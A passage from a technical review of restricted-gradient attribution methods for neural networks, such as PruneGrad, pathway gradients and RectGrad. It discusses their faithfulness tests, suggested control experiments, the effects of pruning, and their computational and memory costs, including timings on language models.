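In the small network at (2, 1), with p = ½, the average gradient over random sub-networks is (0.25, 0.25), which ranks the features the same way as the plain gradient, (1, 1). The gradient from a single random sub-network is a noisy version of this average. Random sub-networks should therefore score about as badly as the plain gradient, or worse, unless the tests reward sparsity itself. The formula is not exact for a ResNet, because skip connections create paths of different lengths.

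A more demanding control would separate the effect of which channels a pathway keeps from the effect of which positions it keeps. PruneGrad and the pathway gradient select individual positions within each channel. If the highest contributions in the late layers lie over the object, freezing all other neurons stops the gradient from reaching much of the background, whatever features the remaining neurons detect. The control would keep as many neurons at each position as the pathway does, but choose their channels at random. If the resulting map scored just as well, the method would mainly be locating the object, as Grad-CAM does.

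Multiplying the plain gradient by an enlarged Grad-CAM map gives a version of this control that takes even less compute. Khakzar and colleagues left out Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM by guided backpropagation, because it inherits guided backpropagation's problems. The plain gradient does not have those problems, so their objection would not apply.

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* compares RectGrad with thresholded full-network maps. Kim and colleagues worried that RectGrad might look good merely because its maps are sparse, so in the visual comparison they kept only the top 5% of each competing map. RectGrad still looked cleaner. They also thresholded the competing maps in the numerical tests to make the sparsity similar.

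That precaution makes sense for a picture but may have spoiled the ROAR comparison. If the cut-off was again 5%, the other 95% of pixels in a competing map were tied at zero. ROAR's smallest removal was 10%, so about half of the pixels removed at that level would have come from the ties, and nearly all of them at larger removals. RectGrad's own maps are sparse enough to have the same problem. This could explain why every ROAR score in that experiment was so close to the score for random removal.

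The benchmark results for PruneGrad and the pathway gradient come from one research group, and no other group seems to have repeated the ROAR or LeRF comparisons. Lin and colleagues used pathways selected by NeuronMCT, but they pruned the network to those pathways and measured its confidence, and did not test the resulting maps. Two other groups have, however, tested RectGrad.

ROAR leaks the class through the shape of its masks, so a new comparison could also use a test that does not. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant called Eval-X, which trains a proxy network on images with each pixel masked independently with 50% probability. The network learns to handle missing pixels without training on the masks of any attribution method. It would still be trained on scattered holes and tested on solid ones, so results for smooth maps would need caution here too.

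### Does a restricted gradient explain a different function?

Even if all these controls favoured restricted gradients, one could still object that restricted gradients explain the wrong function. A gradient describes how a function changes, and freezing some neurons creates a function that changes differently. For example, with h1 and g1 as the pathway, the frozen small network ignores x2 altogether, so someone who asked about the original network gets the exact gradient of a different one.

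Khakzar and colleagues could first reply that freezing preserves the output and every activation, but agreement at one input constrains the gradient very little. For example, the constant function y = 3 has the same output as the small network at (2, 1), but its gradient is zero. Preserving the activations shows that the sub-network is part of the computation that took place, but not that an explanation of that computation can leave out the frozen neurons.

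The second reply is that the tests used the original network, which is true of LeRF but not of ROAR. For LeRF, Khakzar and colleagues used the restricted network in both papers only to rank the pixels, then removed those pixels from the original network's input. ROAR trains a new network on altered images, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* warns that a conclusion drawn from the retrained model might not hold for the one under study.

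Even LeRF tests only whether a ranking is useful. A ranking from another classifier, or from a person who outlined the object, could still score well on the original network. Khakzar and colleagues conclude that the attribution results also validate the selected pathways. Supporting that conclusion requires the random and location controls, because a good map shows that the pathway leads to the right pixels, but not that the network depended on it.

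The small network shows how a removal test can favour the frozen function for the wrong reason. The table compares the original output with that of the frozen network and with a straight-line prediction from the full gradient, which is x1 + x2:

| Input | Original network | Frozen network | Prediction from the full gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (2, 1.1) | 3.1 | 3 | 3.1 |
| (2, 0) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
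| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

LeRF removes x2 first, which changes the input to (2, 0). The frozen network correctly predicts that the output stays at 3, while the full gradient does not. But the frozen network outputs 3 because it holds h2 at 1, as if x2 were still there, whereas the original network outputs 3 because g2 switches on. Testing the original network's output does not reveal this difference. If x2 changes only slightly, or if both features are removed, the full gradient predicts the result correctly and the frozen network does not.

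The objection is decisive if someone presents a restricted gradient as the sensitivity of the original network, and Khakzar and colleagues concede this for PruneGrad. The map can still be an accurate but partial account of what flowed through the most important neurons, provided that it comes with the selection rule and the share of the output left out.

*Playing the Network Backward* takes a position close to the second. When it concentrates the backward pass of its routing game on dominant pathways, it keeps the values computed for the standard game, because recomputing them at the new temperature would change the forward activations, and the aim was to explain the network's actual forward pass. The paper treats the concentrated version as a deformation of the standard rule. That description also seems right for a pathway gradient, which is computed from the original forward pass but includes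 only part of that computation in the backward pass. Whether the discarded part mattered has to be tested by experiment.

### Networks pruned permanently

The objection does not apply if the smaller network is the one people use, because its gradient then explains the model that makes the predictions. Studies of this kind test whether pruned models are easier to explain, which is a different question from whether a sub-network explains the original better. *Explainability-Inspired Layer-Wise Pruning of Deep Neural Networks for Efficient Object Detection* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its review of earlier work, some of which prunes the relevance map for each input without changing the network.

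*Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025) used a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The procedure was as follows:

1. Train the network from random starting weights.
2. Remove a share of the weights, choosing the smallest ones across the whole network.
3. Return the surviving weights to their starting values and train again.
4. Repeat, removing more weights each time.

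Accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 85.6% at every pruning level up to 70%, compared with 84.2% for the unpruned network. The researchers then tested plain gradients and Integrated Gradients with ROAD, removing the highest-scoring pixels first. A map counts as more faithful if accuracy falls more steeply.

The ROAD score for plain gradients peaked with 20% of the weights removed and stayed above the unpruned level afterwards. The score for Integrated Gradients hardly changed up to 20%, improved from 30% onward and was highest at 50% to 70%. In this experiment too, a map's appearance was a poor guide to its score. Both kinds of map looked sharper up to about 30%, but background noise returned from 50%, where Integrated Gradients reached its best scores.

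The researchers also looked at what the network had learned about parachutes by grouping its activations into recurring visual patterns, called concepts. In the unpruned network, the main concepts were brightly coloured canopies against the sky. These remained after light pruning, but from 30% pruning onward they increasingly mixed with water, folds of fabric and unrelated textures. By 70%, one concept still showed parachutes clearly and most of the others were mixed or irrelevant, although accuracy had barely changed. This part of the study covered a single class and relied on visual judgement.

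*Smaller is Better* (2025), by largely the same group, found a similar benefit for traffic-sign classifiers. For plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, nearly all the pruning methods produced steeper accuracy curves than ordinary training did. The pruned models also beat adversarially trained models, which are known for their clean maps.

A removal curve depends on the model as well as the map, so comparing maps from different networks is less reliable than comparing maps from the same one. If pruning makes a classifier more fragile, its accuracy will fall faster as pixels are removed, even if the map is no better. To correct for this, one can also remove pixels in random order on each model and measure how much better the attribution ranking does.

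*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) did this for pruned vision transformers on 2,000 images, and the result depended on the measure. In the original model, the attribution map scored 0.20 higher than a random order on the insertion test. This advantage grew by 0.05 in models pruned by 70% and by 0.03 in models pruned by 90%, all of which were trained after pruning to imitate the original. But when the researchers divided each insertion score by the model's confidence on the intact image, the pruned models did worse than the original, clearly so at 90%.

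A model fine-tuned without pruning had an advantage of 0.32, larger than that of either pruned model. Extra training can therefore improve attribution scores without sparsity. The ResNet-18 study retrained its pruned networks repeatedly and compared them with the ordinary unpruned one, so extra training could explain some of the improvement it found.

A random control does exist for permanent pruning. *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) compared Grad-CAM maps from medical image classifiers pruned in four ways, including random removal. Random pruning did worst, with maps that were often diffuse, dominated by edges or almost blank. Removing the smallest weights also gave poor maps at extreme sparsity. Plenty of activations survived, but the gradients that Grad-CAM uses to weight its channels had collapsed.

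This result supports the modest claim that it matters which parts of a network remain, and that active neurons are not enough if no useful gradient passes through them. Permanent random pruning damages the classifier itself, so a poor attribution map may accurately describe the damaged model. The result therefore doesn't show how a random pathway in the original network would perform, since freezing random neurons for one image would leave the prediction intact.

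For language models, the evidence is less encouraging. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from several models. The pruned and original models mostly relied on similar top features, but the similarity declined as more layers were removed. Faithfulness scores rose and fell, often more sharply than accuracy and without tracking it. A pruned model that still answers correctly can therefore have explanations that are much more or less faithful than the original's, so anyone who deploys one needs to test its attributions again.

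## What restriction costs and when it saves computation

A restricted gradient uses fewer neurons than an ordinary one but usually takes more computation. Most methods have to run the whole network to determine which neurons to keep, and the hardware then does nearly as much work for the sub-network as for the full one. Restriction saves time when it removes whole blocks of the network, or when one such selection is reused for many explanations.

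### Passes per explanation

Khakzar and colleagues treat the number of passes through the network as the deciding factor in an attribution method's cost. A backward pass that computes only the input's gradient takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, because it multiplies by the same weights in the opposite direction. (Training takes about twice as much, because it also computes a gradient for every weight.) For one input and one output, the counts are:

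| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| Guided backpropagation, RectGrad | 1 | 1 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronMCT | 1 | 2 |
| PruneGrad | 2 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 50 | 20 to 50 |
| Distillation Guided Routing, gates only | about 31 | 30 |
| Pathway gradient, NeuronIntGrad | at least 51 | at least 51 |
| Selective gradient clipping | 501 | 500 |

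The pathway gradient needs one fewer forward pass than PruneGrad because freezing doesn't change any activations. Selecting the highest scores adds little computation, since it takes time roughly proportional to the number of neurons, as Khakzar and colleagues note for their pathways.

Their figure of 50 steps for NeuronIntGrad may be too low. The formula scales the activations of one layer at a time, so applying it exactly takes 50 steps per layer, although each step can start at that layer instead of at the input. For a network with ten hidden layers that each require the same amount of computation, this is equivalent to about 250 full forward passes and 250 full backward passes. Fifty steps are enough for all layers only in a ReLU network without biases, where scaling the input scales all the activations by the same factor.

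Methods that optimise are expensive too. The 30 steps of Distillation Guided Routing only find the gates, and an attribution map would then need a gradient of its own. For selective gradient clipping, *Beyond Output Faithfulness* includes tests of cheaper settings on VGG-16, using the rule that blocks changes in both directions:

| Setting | Steps in total | Insertion (higher is better) | Squared error of activations (lower is better) |
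|---|---|---|---|
| 5 levels, 100 steps each | 500 | 0.512 | 0.545 |
| 3 levels, 100 steps each | 300 | 0.509 | 0.568 |
| 5 levels, 50 steps each | 250 | 0.491 | 0.624 |
| 5 levels, 300 steps each | 1,500 | 0.518 | 0.521 |

Dropping two levels saves 40% of the work at little cost, while tripling the steps gains almost nothing.

The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. A graphics processor (GPU) can process several Integrated Gradients points at once because they don't depend on one another, but optimisation steps must run one after another.

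### Why fewer neurons can mean the same arithmetic

PruneGrad's selection step already includes a full forward and backward pass, so the method takes at least as much computation as a plain gradient. RectGrad avoids this because it selects neurons during the backward pass. At its usual setting, only 2% of the neurons in each layer pass a gradient, so hardware that skipped the rest could avoid nearly all of the backward computation. The forward pass would still be needed, which limits the total saving to about half.

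Ordinary software doesn't skip the rest. In the small network at (2, 1), the gradients arriving at h1 and h2 are

- h1: 1·1 + 1·0 = 1
- h2: 1·1 + (−3)·0 = 1

Because g2 passes no gradient, two of the four multiplications are by zero, but a standard matrix routine performs them anyway. To save work, the program has to build a smaller matrix without g2, which leaves two multiplications. Removing h2 as well leaves one.

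In a fully connected network, each neuron has its own weights, so the program can drop the weights of a removed neuron. In a convolutional network, all the positions in a channel share a filter. PruneGrad and the pathway gradient choose individual positions, which leaves scattered zeros, and the program can drop a filter only if no position in its channel survives.

GPUs are bad at skipping scattered zeros. *A Novel Compiler Transformation for Fast Sparse Matrix Multiplication in GPUs* (2025) notes that people commonly run sparse networks with dense matrix multiplication, which processes the zeros too. A sparse routine has to store and look up the position of each remaining number. According to Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating GPU Inference of Large Language Models with Moderately Unstructured Sparse Weight Matrices*, these positions can take up as much space as the numbers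 when half of the matrix is zero. They report that no earlier GPU routine beat dense multiplication at that level of sparsity. Their routine does so on an H100 GPU with small batches of 16 or 32, but it relies on a storage format prepared before the model runs. This suits permanently pruned weights, but an explanation that selects different neurons for every input would have to prepare the format again each time.

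Some GPUs have circuits that can nearly double the speed of a multiplication when the weights follow a regular pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four consecutive weights are zero. *Compression Trinity* (2026) points out that the backward pass uses the transposed weights, which may not fit this pattern. For example, if every row of a 4 × 4 matrix has its two nonzero weights in the first two columns, the rows fit, but the transposed matrix has two full rows that don't. Even in the forward pass, fewer multiplications don't guarantee a faster run. *Realizable N:M Sparse Transformer Inference via Search-Kernel Co-Design* (2026) attributes this to extra decoding and irregular memory access, which matter most when dense multiplication is already very efficient.

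A regular pattern also limits what one can keep. Lu, Wang and colleagues compare pruned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The full model's perplexity was 5.47. With half of the weights removed by the better of two pruning methods, it rose to 6.88 when no pattern was required and to 11.3 when the method had to follow the 2:4 pattern. A sub-network forced into a regular pattern may likewise lose neurons that an unrestricted ranking would keep.

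Selecting neurons separately for each input also makes it harder to process inputs together. If each of 32 images in a batch kept a random 30% of the neurons, only about one neuron in 90,000 could be skipped for the whole batch. Real selections overlap more than random ones, but the batch still needs far more of the network than any one image does.

### Removing whole channels, heads and layers

Removing whole channels produces smaller dense matrices, which run quickly on ordinary hardware. The arithmetic in a convolutional layer is proportional to the number of input channels times output channels, so keeping a share p of the channels in every layer leaves about p² of the arithmetic. If the 13.51% of VGG-16's channels that Distillation Guided Routing kept were spread evenly over the layers, about 1.8% of the convolutional arithmetic would remain.

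The saving is much smaller when the layers that do most of the computation keep all their filters, as in the class-specific networks of Yu and colleagues. They reduced only the last six convolutional layers, which do about 39% of the convolutional multiplications in a standard VGG-16 on 32-by-32-pixel CIFAR-10 images. Removing 90% of the filters in those layers therefore saves about 38% of the total, which would make the network at most 1.6 times as fast.

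Transformers have larger components that can be removed. Dropping an attention head removes its share of the query, key, value and output matrices. Freezing an entire attention or MLP block saves more computation, because the gradient can flow through the skip connection and the program doesn't have to backpropagate through the block. If all the blocks required the same computation, freezing half of them would halve the computation in the backward pass.

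Leaving a layer out of an explanation doesn't always save computation. *FocusViT* (Ali, Raza and colleagues, 2026) combines attention maps from different layers of a vision transformer and skips the layers that make the result less faithful. If a method of this kind skips layer 10 but uses the gradient at layer 5, it still has to backpropagate through layer 10.

### When a selection pays for itself

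Suppose a full explanation costs F, a restricted one costs R, and selecting the sub-network costs S. For k explanations with the same sub-network, restriction is cheaper when

S + k·R < k·F, which means k > S / (F − R)

If R is as large as F, the selection never saves computation. For a single plain gradient, F is 2 passes and PruneGrad's selection also takes 2, so the total would equal F even if the restricted pass required no computation.

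A sub-network selected once for a whole class is more likely to save computation. Scoring the filters on 1,000 images of the class, for example, takes one forward and one backward pass per image, so S is 2,000 passes. If the smaller network saves 38% in both directions, as in the VGG-16 calculation, each explanation takes the equivalent of 1.24 full passes instead of 2. The savings offset the selection passes after 2,000 / 0.76, or about 2,630 explanations.

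That calculation assumes pruning. Freezing needs each removed neuron's value for the new input, which takes a full forward pass to compute. Only the backward pass then requires less computation, so the saving falls to 0.38 passes and the break-even point doubles to about 5,260 explanations.

A selection can also be reused within one explanation. Integrated Gradients with 50 points takes 100 passes. If a selection that took 2 passes halved the computation at every point, the total would be 52 passes, and the first two points would save as much computation as the selection used. But a selection made at the input may not suit the rest of the path. On the small network, the path from the baseline (1, 0) to (2, 1) starts where g2 is active, while a selection made at (2, 1) would leave g2 out. The scores would then be (1, 1), which sum to 2, instead of (1.25, 0.25), which sum to 1.5, so part of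 the saving comes from calculating something different.

Whether PruneGrad saves computation also depends on the method it is compared with. Its 4 passes take twice the computation of a plain gradient but one twenty-fifth that of 50-point Integrated Gradients. Someone who would otherwise use Integrated Gradients saves a lot of time with PruneGrad, but the saving comes from using fewer points, not from the size of the sub-network.

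### Memory

A backward pass also needs information saved from the forward pass. For a plain input gradient in a ReLU network, the forward pass only has to save which neurons were active and the positions of the maxima in any max-pooling layers. Wang and colleagues mention that a method with a gate for every neuron needs about 13 million gates on VGG-16. Storing one bit for each of these neurons takes 1.6 megabytes, while storing their activations as 32-bit numbers, as most software does, takes 52 megabytes.

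Restriction tends to increase memory use. NeuronMCT ranks all the neurons in the network together, so it has to keep every activation and score, about 104 megabytes in total, until the backward pass ends. RectGrad needs the activations too, but can discard each layer's scores once it has applied the threshold. Selective gradient clipping keeps a second copy of the convolutional activations for comparison with the original image. Distillation Guided Routing adds almost no memory, because it has only about 4,000 gates.

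In principle, a program does not need to save information for frozen neurons, because no gradient passes through them. But a method that ranks neurons by their gradients can select which ones to freeze only after the forward pass, when the program has already saved this information for every neuron. Freezing therefore saves memory only if the selection is known before the forward pass. A class-level network with whole filters removed also has fewer weights to store, so it could run on a device with too little memory for the full network, although selecting it requires a machine with enough memory for the full network.

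For a single image, these amounts are small compared with the weights, which take about 550 megabytes in VGG-16. They matter more when a method processes many copies of an input at once. Integrated Gradients, for example, can save time by running several points together, but each point needs its own set of activations.

### Running times on language models

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, timed attribution methods on film reviews with two language models, using a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. These are the average times per review in seconds:

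| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Plain gradient | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Gradient times input | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.95 | 1.35 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 points | 6.45 | 9.05 |
| ReAGent, which replaces tokens | 17.50 | 18.70 |
| Value Zeroing, which blanks out tokens | 45.20 | 47.80 |

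On Llama, Integrated Gradients with 16 points took about ten times as long as computing one gradient, not 16 times. Huang and Chan processed the points in batches of 8, a size they chose partly to limit memory use, and batching probably explains much of the difference.

The timings for Grad-ELLM come close to testing how much time a shorter backward pass saves. Grad-ELLM takes the gradient only as far back as the attention outputs of chosen layers, then combines it with the values and attention scores there to score the tokens. On Llama, it took half as long as computing a plain gradient and only 0.01 seconds longer than reading the attention weights, which needs no backward pass. This suggests that stopping early can save nearly all the time the backward pass takes.

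The comparison isn't controlled, however. Grad-ELLM differs from the plain gradient in its formula as well as its depth, and Huang and Chan ran the baselines through a general-purpose library, whose overhead may explain some of the gap. The saving also depends on the layers chosen. Huang and Chan considered 1, 4, 8, 16 or 32 layers, and with all 32 the gradient has to travel back through almost all of Llama. Stopping early also doesn't select a critical sub-network in PruneGrad's sense, because every neuron above the stopping point still passes its gradient.

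Choosing the depth also takes computation. Huang and Chan chose it for each dataset and model by computing two faithfulness curves at each of the five depths. Each curve has 19 points, and each point averages 15 randomly masked copies of the text, so one review needs 2,850 forward passes. An explanation with Grad-ELLM saves at most about one backward pass. If forward and backward passes take similar time, tuning on one review takes as much time as restriction saves over nearly 3,000 later explanations. Fixing the depth in advance would avoid this computation, but the best depth varied between datasets and models.
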